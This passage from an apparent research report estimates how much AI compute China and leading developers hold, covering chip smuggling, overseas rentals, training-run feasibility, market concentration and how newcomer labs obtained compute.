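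Counts seem more likely to be too low for China than for the United States. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data on Chinese systems up to July 2025 as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is generally opaque.

The dataset assigns machines to countries by location, and many of them belong to cloud companies that rent them out over the internet.

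### Huawei's Horinger site and Colossus 2

A close study of one site can be far more precise than a list of hundreds of sites. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a report on Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the site has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

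Epoch AI relied on satellite images more than on official data, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish press account of the report. It counted and measured the cooling units, calculated how much heat they could remove, and inferred how much electricity the chips could use. Four buildings have the dense cooling that AI chips need, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Epoch AI roughly checked its estimate against the site's substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts). To get from electricity to chips, it used Huawei's chip sales and allowed for a delay between sale and installation.

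Three of the four buildings at the Huawei Horinger site were running by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI assumed that about 76 per cent of the racks were occupied, the reported rate for the area, and estimated the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. Xataka reports about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. The assumed occupancy rate is a weak point in the estimate, but even with every rack full, the site would have only about 9 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

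In Epoch AI's record of the largest data centres, Google's site at Papillion reached 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and xAI's Colossus reached 100,000 three weeks later, so Horinger was about two years behind. China's lag behind the United States could be shorter, since Horinger may not be China's largest site.

Even so, 81,000 H100-equivalents could carry out a training run of 2.8×10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation. That is nearly eight times the estimate for GLM-4-Plus, the largest run on record for a Chinese developer. At 25 per cent utilisation, the run would be nearly five times as large as that estimate.

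### Chips by owner and by destination

Another way to count chips is to start with the manufacturers. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) takes Epoch AI's estimates of the chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold or made for themselves, and assigns them to owners using financial reports, analysts' estimates and Epoch AI's own research on data centres. By this count, Chinese customers owned just over 5 per cent of the total computing power at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned over 70 per cent. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

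This method misses much less than a list of sites does, because it counts a chip even if nobody knows which building it is in. But the chips are difficult to assign, because manufacturers seldom name their customers and a buyer may not be the final user.

In October 2026 Epoch AI added the AI Chip Imports explorer, which counts chips by destination. It combines customs records from many countries with data on domestic production. Epoch AI found that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The explorer counts servers that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia as Malaysian.

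China's customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap is not proof, because two countries' trade statistics can also differ for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit. But it suggests that a count based on Chinese import records would include some smuggled chips that a count by owner leaves out.

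### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nobody can observe this total directly, so Epoch AI estimated it in two ways, from the chips that left legal supply chains and from the market for them inside China.

The estimate from supply chains has three steps:

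1. Epoch AI listed the cases of diverted or missing chips that prosecutors and journalists had made public. They add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nine-tenths of this.
2. It reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China.
3. It scaled the result up to allow for undetected cases. Its central assumption was that a quarter of the smuggled compute had come to light.

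This gives a median of 530,000.

Epoch AI made its estimate from the Chinese market by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold, then adding an allowance for buyers who bypass the sellers. Press reports suggested that there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The resulting median is 700,000 chips. This estimate and the supply-chain estimate both came from Monte Carlo simulations, which draw random values for each uncertain quantity many times and record the spread of results. Epoch AI averaged the draws from the two simulations, giving more weight to the supply-chain one.

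The supply-chain estimate depends most on the detection rate. Epoch AI considered rates from 10 to 80 per cent, a range that changes the total eightfold, and little direct evidence exists to narrow it. The central value of 25 per cent is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either.

The published range may also be too narrow. Averaging two estimates shrinks the range, which is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent. Some of the same cases appear in both estimates, and both rely heavily on investigative journalism.

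Two other estimates are lower but well within the range. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the figure for 2024 at 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The estimates are not independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. ChinaTalk built on the think tank's estimate, and Epoch AI used parts of it for the Chinese market. Much of the difference between ChinaTalk and Epoch AI comes from the kinds of chip they assume. Epoch AI thinks that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, in which one B200 counts as roughly 2.5 H100s.

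Epoch AI's figures also imply that China had a total of about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, about a third of them smuggled. Epoch AI describes the publicly alleged smuggling cases, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, as about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself. That implies about 1.2 million legal and domestic H100-equivalents, to which Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling adds 660,000. At the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggling, the total would be 1.5 million, a fifth of it smuggled. At the high end, it would be 2.8 million, more than half of it smuggled.

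Since 660,000 H100-equivalents are about 3 per cent of the world's stock, the world total is about 22 million. China's share is 5 to 6 per cent without smuggled chips and 8 to 9 per cent with them. The higher range is close to the 10 per cent from customs records, so Epoch AI's counts of chips inside China roughly agree.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

A count by headquarters should also include the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which are probably the least certain part of the total.

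ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, added them to legal purchases, smuggled chips and domestic production. Its estimate for China was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is 14 per cent of a world total of 20 million.

A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, reaches the same 2.8 million H100-equivalents by instead estimating how much compute Chinese AI services need. It estimates that inference, which means running finished models for users, needs 237,000 H100-equivalents working around the clock. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55 per cent of the time, so this requires 431,000 of them. Training needs another 128,000, for a total of about 560,000. The article then assumes that these are only 20 per cent of China's chips and that the rest are in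 reserve, in transit, between jobs or not yet fully online.

That last assumption largely determines the answer. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10 to 30 per cent reasonable, which would put the stock between 5.6 million (at 10 per cent) and 1.9 million (at 30 per cent). The match between the two articles is therefore only a weak check, though their figures were not compared until both were finished.

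By November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* had a new model of Chinese compute, which attributed about a fifth of the total to chips rented abroad, down from more than a third in ChinaTalk's April estimate. Among clusters of more than 2,000 chips, which ChinaTalk considers usable for training the most advanced models, the rented share is a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk describes these numbers as illustrative.

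The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, has published similar figures. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian press report from October 2026, gives the institute's total for China as 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including 1 million rented abroad.

Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad matter more for the largest Chinese run than their share of the stock suggests, because they sit in bigger clusters than chips in China. According to ChinaTalk, sites in Johor in Malaysia and on the Indonesian island of Batam, with tenants that are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor hold 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at such places, so they must average at least 220,000 H100-equivalents each, nearly three times the capacity of Horinger. Tenants may share a site,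 but the largest Chinese run of 2026 could easily have taken place in Malaysia. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent more than a small cluster to Chinese companies. It could reduce this capacity considerably, depending on how officials apply it.

The table sets the counts side by side. The second row is the first plus Epoch AI's median for smuggling.

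| Count | Date | Smuggled chips | Chips rented abroad | Chinese stock (H100-equivalents) | Chinese share of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by owner | End of 2025 | No | No | 1.2 million | 5–6% |
| Epoch AI, with smuggling | End of 2025 | Yes | No | 1.9 million | 8–9% |
| Epoch AI, by destination | 2022 to 2026 | Probably some | No | – | 10% |
| Pilz and colleagues, known sites | March 2025 | Only at known sites | No | – | 15% |
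| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | Yes | Yes | 2.8 million | 14% |
| Institute for Progress | October 2026 | Yes | Yes | 4.6 million | – |

Some of the increase down the table reflects growth over time. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A year-old figure for a country's stock of chips is therefore badly out of date, and a forecaster who divides an American figure from late 2026 by a Chinese one from late 2025 will overstate the gap.

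### Why official Chinese figures are higher

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, has reportedly estimated that China has 39 per cent of the world's computing power and the United States 31 per cent. If China's share were the same for the chips Epoch AI counts, it would have had about 8.6 million of the world's 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is nearly twice the top of ChinaTalk's range, which includes chips rented abroad.

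A difference in definitions is much more likely than China actually having so many chips. To have that many, China would need either smuggling several times larger than Epoch AI's upper estimate or domestic factories producing far more than anyone has detected. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2026 to be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

Compute totals can also differ in numerical precision. The Chinese government set a target of 105 exaFLOPS of AI compute for 2025, according to Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025). An exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second. If these are 16-bit operations, the target equals about 106,000 H100s. If they are ordinary 32-bit operations, which an H100 performs at about 6.7×10^13 per second, it equals about 1.6 million. A total that mixes the two, or that adds ordinary servers to AI chips, cannot be converted into H100-equivalents.

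Totals can also include planned capacity. Strider and SCSP cite a Chinese institute's count of more than 250 AI data centres that were "built or announced" by mid-2024. The gap between planned and built capacity can be large, as at the energy company Envision's Galaxy campus, also in Inner Mongolia. *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reported that the campus had begun operating and quoted the company's claim that it could support a million graphics chips. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* reports that Envision had built the first 120 megawatts. That would give a million chips 120 watts each, while a single H100 can draw 700. The claim makes sense only for the finished campus, and finished data centres can also be half empty.

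The United States also has no official figure to compare with China's. Private companies own most American AI infrastructure and measure it by different standards, as The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) points out. A Chinese institute must therefore estimate the American share, and it could easily miss chips that never appear on the open market. The article's headline figure comes from dividing China's official total by the country's computing power in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. Entry to the ranking is voluntary, so the result mainly shows how few Chinese machines are in it. The article says that the official total and the Top500 figure are not directly comparable.

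Official totals are best left out of forecasts of the largest training run. Counts of advanced chips are also incomplete, but analysts say what is missing, so other researchers can correct for it.

### From a stock to a single run

The hardware count from the previous section also works in reverse. Given the size of a run, its length and its utilisation, one can solve for the number of chips:

chips = C / (peak speed × utilisation × time)

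For a run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days (8.64×10^6 seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation, using the H100's 16-bit peak speed:

10^27 / (9.89×10^14 × 0.4 × 8.64×10^6) ≈ 290,000

By Epoch AI's figures, this is about 15 per cent of the 1.9 million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025. Because of uncertainty about smuggling, the share could be from 10 to 20 per cent. The table adds two known runs and a lower utilisation of 25 per cent, the middle of the range Denain and Wu assume for Nvidia's H800.

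| Run, completed in 100 days | Chips needed at 40% | Share of Chinese stock | Chips needed at 25% | Share of Chinese stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6×10^25 FLOP (GLM-4-Plus) | 10,500 | 0.6% | 17,000 | 0.9% |
| 5×10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 146,000 | 8% | 234,000 | 12% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 293,000 | 15% | 468,000 | 25% |

China therefore had enough chips at the end of 2025 for a training run twice the size of Grok 4's. If the Institute for Progress is right about 2026, such a run would now take only about 6 per cent of China's stock of chips. The largest known Chinese run would have needed less than 1 per cent, so the size of the stock cannot explain why Chinese runs have been so small.

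This is partly because the chips are dispersed. A training run needs its chips under one developer's control and in one place, or in a few places with very fast links between them. If 1.9 million H100-equivalents were spread evenly over 250 data centres, each would have 7,600. Smuggled chips are probably more scattered than most. In a New York Times article, one Chinese seller said that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and the largest single order the article described was for 2,000. Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 of its Atlas 900 A3 systems, which hold up to 384 chips each. Together these could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 100 days, but Horinger has only enough 910C chips to fill about 270 of them.

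Counting in H100-equivalents also overstates the capability of the Chinese stock, because a chip reaches its peak speed only if data arrives fast enough. Nvidia's B200 can move data to and from its memory almost twice as fast as the Ascend 910C, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has fast memory, which makes it good for inference, but its arithmetic speed is only about 15 per cent of an H100's. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought 1.5 million H20s, which make up nearly half of their legal foreign purchases in H100-equivalents. A 10^27 FLOP training run using only H20s would need almost 2 million of them, more than China ever bought.

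Networking can partly make up for weak chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 linked Ascend 910Cs, is faster than Nvidia's comparable system of 72 Blackwell chips, even though each Huawei chip is only a third as fast. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes this linking technology as a generation ahead of Nvidia's. But with five times as many chips, a developer has five times as many that can fail during a run, and needs more electricity and more connections for the same result. Xataka cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as energy-efficient as Chinese ones, so a Chinese site with the same power supply would have only 40 per cent of the compute.

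It is still unclear how well very large training runs work on Chinese chips. The food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on a domestic cluster of 50,000 chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. If the chips were as fast as the 910C, such a cluster could do about 8×10^25 FLOP in 100 days at 25 per cent utilisation. That would be more than twice the Chinese record, but Meituan may have run it for much less time. Some evidence also suggests that leading Chinese developers prefer foreign hardware. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories show signs of Blackwell chips. The laboratories could only have rented these chips or obtained them through smuggling.

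Finally, most chips are used for things other than the largest training runs. In ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese demand, inference uses more than three times as many chips as training. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 230 days on the 128,000 H100-equivalents left for training, at 40 per cent utilisation, even if every Chinese developer stopped all other training. A company could move chips from inference to training, but it would have to turn away paying users.

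Most of these obstacles exist in the United States too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* argues that the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI compute. But the United States has a larger margin. A 10^27 FLOP run needs less than 2 per cent of the American stock, and Colossus 2 alone has about four times the necessary chips. In China, the same run needs more chips than Epoch AI has found at Horinger and probably more than most developers can rent.

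This may be why the gap in largest runs looks wider than the gap in stocks. By Epoch AI's customs count, the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, but at the start of 2026 its record run was 14 times as large as China's. If runs were proportional to stocks, the Chinese record would be about 7×10^25 FLOP. Outsiders could also have missed a large Chinese run, which would explain part of the difference.

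### How much research compute goes into the final run

Denain and Wu estimated the share of research compute that three companies spent on final training runs. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) had to disclose their spending on research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. For OpenAI, Denain and Wu used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024. For each Chinese company, they converted the training compute of its released models into dollars, using assumed utilisation and rental prices, and divided the result by the company's total spending on research compute. The last column of the table shows the spending multiplied by the share.

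| Company | Research compute spending | Share on final runs | Spending on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. A follower should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what has worked for the leader. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's high share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 per cent, but this figure is too low because the total still includes the research spending on them.

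These are shares of spending. The shares of FLOP are probably higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. The shares also cover all the models a company released in the period, so the largest single run accounted for a smaller share.

OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute but only 15 times as much on final training runs, so comparing final runs would understate its lead in research. The two ratios are much closer for OpenAI and Z.ai, at 23 for research compute and 18 for final runs. A tenfold gap in largest runs could accompany a gap of anywhere from 10 to more than 20 times in research compute, and three companies are too few to show which is typical.

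The same shares affect how much compute a developer would need for a run of 10^27 FLOP. If spending is proportional to compute, a company that divided its spending as Z.ai does would use about 8×10^27 FLOP for research in the year of such a run. At 40 per cent utilisation, that would occupy 650,000 H100-equivalents all year, a third of the Chinese stock at the end of 2025. Probably no Chinese company had that many for research alone.

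Developers can change how they divide their compute faster than they can add chips. If a company like Z.ai put half of its research compute into final training runs, it could make those runs about four times as large without acquiring more chips. It would have to give up many of the experiments that make a large run worth doing, but a government or company that cared mainly about having the largest run might accept that.

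## Company records: how compute is spread among developers and how newcomers got theirs

A national stock of chips can support a large training run only if a single developer can use enough of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute of five American developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Meta's AI division) and SpaceXAI (xAI's name since SpaceX bought it). The estimates are in H100-equivalents and cover all the chips a developer can use for research, training and serving users, whoever owns them.

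| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range, end of 2025 | Share of the five, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

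OpenAI had just under three times as much compute as SpaceXAI, and its estimated range overlaps so much with Google DeepMind's that either could have had the most. SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five developers but has the largest known training run. That run, Grok 4, took an estimated 246 million H100-hours, which OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied in six days. Who holds the record depends on how much compute a developer is willing to put into one model, as well as on how much it has.

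All five could have done larger training runs. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days needs 293,000 H100-equivalents, which is 17 per cent of what OpenAI had and 48 per cent of what SpaceXAI had.

### How firm the five estimates are

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its total capacity over time. It did so in units of electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to get from power to chips:

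1. Allow for rounding, and for a 10 per cent chance that the figures include cooling and other building systems.
2. Assume that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix of types as Nvidia's sales, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation.
3. Divide the power by what each type of chip needs, including its share of the servers and network.

The amount of compute a gigawatt can supply depends heavily on the mix of chips. Including its share of the other equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, so a gigawatt runs about 690,000 of them. A Blackwell-generation GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, so a gigawatt of GB200s comes to 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million estimated from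 power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

Anthropic's figure starts from a less reliable source, a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small, but Anthropic's spending suggests an even smaller number. Its cloud bill for 2025 was 42 per cent of OpenAI's, while the memo put its power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, and it uses many chips designed by Amazon and Google, which cost less than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic has 470,000 H100-equivalents, and that a site in Mississippi that probably also serves Anthropic has another 200,000.

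The hard part of estimating compute for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs is working out each lab's share of its parent company's chips. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 69 per cent of them were running and that DeepMind had 46 per cent of those. Google has said that about half its AI compute goes to its cloud business, but DeepMind's share of each half is largely guesswork. Meta uses much of its compute to choose which posts and advertisements to show users, and Epoch AI calls its estimate of the lab's share "pretty rough".

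SpaceXAI's figure is the firmest, because SpaceX described its data centres in the documents for its stock-market listing. (The documentation has a slightly later version of the estimate, 635,000.)

### Owners and users

Most of the companies that own the most chips do not train the largest models. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major stand-alone developer that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI.

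Compute use is less concentrated than ownership. The five developers in the table had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents between them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number running worldwide at the end of 2025 at roughly 16 million, so the five had about 38 per cent. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video models, and other uses.

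This split between owners and users helps newcomers. A start-up with enough money can rent tens of thousands of chips without building its own data centers, and many of the world's chips are not yet controlled by the leading developers. But the companies that rent out chips can also have a stake in which developers succeed. Google rents chips to Anthropic while competing with it, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic.

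The explorer does not yet cover Chinese developers, though Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) says that in principle it should. Company accounts provide a little of the missing information. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, more than ten times what MiniMax and Zhipu AI together spent on research compute. MiniMax and Zhipu AI are not among China's richest developers, and ByteDance and Alibaba probably have far more compute. Revenue limits Chinese developers in general, since Epoch AI estimates that the country's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

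### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each participant's share of the market, add up the squares and multiply by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If two developers each have half the market, the index is 10,000 × (0.25 + 0.25), or 5,000. If one has 90 per cent and the other 10, it is 8,200. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of developers with equal shares that would produce the same value, which is 2 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

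For the five developers in the table, the index is about 2,200, equivalent to 4.5 equal-sized developers. It was almost the same a year earlier because the five grew at broadly similar rates. But the index depends heavily on who is counted in the market. If the market is all 16 million H100-equivalents, and everyone outside the five is very small, the index falls to about 325.

*Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economics paper on the AI supply chain, applies the index to models using Epoch AI's data. The index by developer was around 490 in 2025, the level that 20 developers with equal shares would produce. The index by country rose from 2,977 in 2023, equivalent to 3.4 countries with equal shares, to 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to 1.8.

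Akimitsu points out that the last figure is provisional because it covers only 23 models released up to July. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries gives exactly 5,539. Moving two of the 16 models to the second country would lower the index to about 4,930. The rise since 2023 does not depend on the 2026 figure, however. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American organisations 68, and those two shares alone contribute 4,040 to the index.

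This count puts China slightly ahead of the United States in 2025 because it gives every model the same weight, as Our World in Data's count does. The sample also seems to include many mid-sized models, since 164 models in one year are far too many to all be near the record for training compute.

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP shows how much the weighting matters. It has compute estimates for 25 models from 12 developers. With one vote per model, the index by developer is about 1,100. Weighted by training compute, it is about 2,300, because xAI made only two of the 25 models but used 39 per cent of the compute. Now add 50 imaginary developers, each with one model of 10^24 FLOP. The index by count drops to about 210, while the index by compute only drops to about 2,200. A crowd of small models makes a field look open even when a few developers use nearly all the compute.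 (The index by compute is itself too dependent on xAI, because eight models on the list, all from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have no estimates.)

Newcomers have fewer choices further up the supply chain. Akimitsu puts the index at 1,410 for cloud companies (measured by revenue), 4,174 for the fast memory that AI chips need, and 8,100 for advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor. A start-up can switch cloud companies, but they all depend on much the same suppliers.

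### How six newcomers got their compute

The table shows the largest estimated training run for each of six organisations that were newcomers at some point in the last five years. Shares are relative to the largest known run at the time.

| Developer | Founded | Chips | Largest estimated run (FLOP) | Share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2023 | Rented from Oracle, then its own | 5×10^26 (Grok 4, July 2025) | Set the record |
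| Anthropic | 2021 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google | 1.5×10^26 (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) | 43% |
| Mistral | 2023 | Rented from cloud companies | 2.1×10^25 (Mistral Large 2, July 2024) | 42% |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Its own Nvidia cluster (for DeepSeek-V3) | At least 9.4×10^24 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026) | 2% |
| Moonshot | 2023 | No public estimate | 4×10^24 to 5×10^24 (Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025) | 1% |
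| Technology Innovation Institute | 2020 | Rented from Amazon | 3.8×10^24 (Falcon 180B, September 2023) | 18% |

Elon Musk's xAI is the only newcomer to have set the record for training compute, and it took about two years. It first rented 20,000 H100s from Oracle to train Grok-2, which came out in August 2024 and used 60 per cent of the record amount of compute. By then xAI was building its own data centre, Colossus, at a cost of $6 billion in 2024, and the first 100,000 chips were running that September. Grok 3 followed in February 2025, with seven times the compute of the previous record.

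xAI had few users to serve at the time, so it could put an unusually large part of its chips into one run. Having so much hardware later gave it another use for them. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent the whole of the first Colossus data centre, and part of the second, to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

**Anthropic**, founded by former OpenAI employees, took longer. Amazon and Google supplied it with both money and chips. Claude 3 Opus reached about a third of the record in March 2024. Claude Opus 4 is the company's largest estimated run, but Epoch AI labels the estimate speculative and thinks the true figure was probably between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26, or 14 to 57 per cent of the record. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had nearly twice as much compute as SpaceXAI, though it had not held the record on any public estimate.

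**Mistral**, a French company, relied on venture capital. Its training compute came within a factor of five of the record in February 2024, ten months after its founding, and within a factor of three in July, with Mistral Large 2. The July estimate is weak. *Compute-intensive models*, a table of Epoch AI's records, says the evidence is so sparse that one can only "hazard a guess". Twelve months later, the training compute of Mistral Large 2 was only 4 per cent of the new record.

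**DeepSeek** has had more influence than any other newcomer in the table except perhaps Anthropic, yet on these estimates it never came within a factor of ten of the record. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund with the same founder, funded it. DeepSeek-R1, the model that made it famous in January 2025, used about 8 per cent of the compute of the record run, Gemini 1.0 Ultra. That is close enough to a tenth for errors in the estimates to matter, and *Compute-intensive models* labels the Gemini figure speculative. If the true figure was below 3.8×10^25, the record would have belonged to GPT-4o or the largest Llama 3.1 model, and DeepSeek-R1 would have been just within a factor of ten.

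**Moonshot**, another Chinese company, is backed by Alibaba and other investors. Its Kimi K2 Thinking took about as much compute to train as DeepSeek-R1 had ten months earlier, but the record for training compute had risen tenfold in the meantime.

The Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, trained the 180-billion-parameter Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens. This took 3.8×10^24 FLOP, or 18 per cent of GPT-4's compute. Aramco, the state-controlled Saudi oil company, reached 22 per cent of the record in 2024 with a model called Metabrain. Universities have done less well, and none has a project on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP. Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That took 6.3×10^24 FLOP, more than Falcon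 but only 1.3 per cent of the record.

### Who forecasters expected in 2019

Case histories are a poor guide to how often newcomers succeed, because people write about the ones that did. A list of candidates made in advance is more useful. The forecasters who agreed on counting rules in 2019 also tried to name every organisation that might plausibly spend more than $20 million on a single experiment. They had little evidence to work from. By Epoch AI's later count, DeepMind was then the only organisation that had published models above 10^23 FLOP, two game-playing systems from 2017.

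A budget of $20 million pays for a training run of roughly 10^25 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, such a run takes about 7 million H100-hours, which would have cost $21 million at the typical 2023 rental price of about $3 an hour, or $14 million at $2 an hour. The table compares the companies on the 2019 list with the 12 developers that, according to Epoch AI, had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and counts Google and DeepMind as one company.

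| | On the 2019 list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Known run above 10^25 FLOP | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia | Anthropic, xAI, Mistral, Inflection AI, Zhipu AI, ByteDance, Huawei, Aramco |
| No known run above 10^25 FLOP | Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Tesla, Intel, Uber, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba | |

The list contained only four of the 12 developers. Four of the eight it missed did not exist yet. The forecasters also named nine companies that had no known run of that size by mid-2025. One of them, Alibaba, probably passed the mark that September with Qwen3-Max, and some of the others may have done so without disclosing it. Epoch AI could not rule out that 22 more models were trained at that scale.

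The forecasters were better at identifying who would have the money than at predicting how companies would use it. Microsoft and Amazon spent heavily on AI compute, but much of that compute went to OpenAI and Anthropic. The forecasters also listed government bodies in the United States, China and Europe, but none of those bodies has a known training run above 10^25 FLOP.

One participant doubted that anyone except the biggest technology companies, governments and perhaps OpenAI could pay for experiments costing billions. That remains untested, because even Grok 4 cost about half a billion dollars by Epoch AI's estimate. But it was a mistake to assume that a new company could not raise about as much money as an old one.

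### A rough base rate

A base rate is how often an event has happened in similar past cases, and it gives forecasters a starting point. Here the event is a newcomer training a model with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run at the time. At least ten organisations have done this since GPT-4's release in March 2023, not counting that year's incumbents, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

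| Newcomer | Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 3.8×10^24 | 18% |
| Inflection AI | Inflection-2 | November 2023 | 1.0×10^25 | 48% |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4 | January 2024 | 1.2×10^25 | 24% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1×10^25 | 22% |
| Aramco | Metabrain | 2024 | 1.1×10^25 | 22% |
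| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8×10^25 | 36% |
| xAI | Grok-2 | August 2024 | 3.0×10^25 | 60% |
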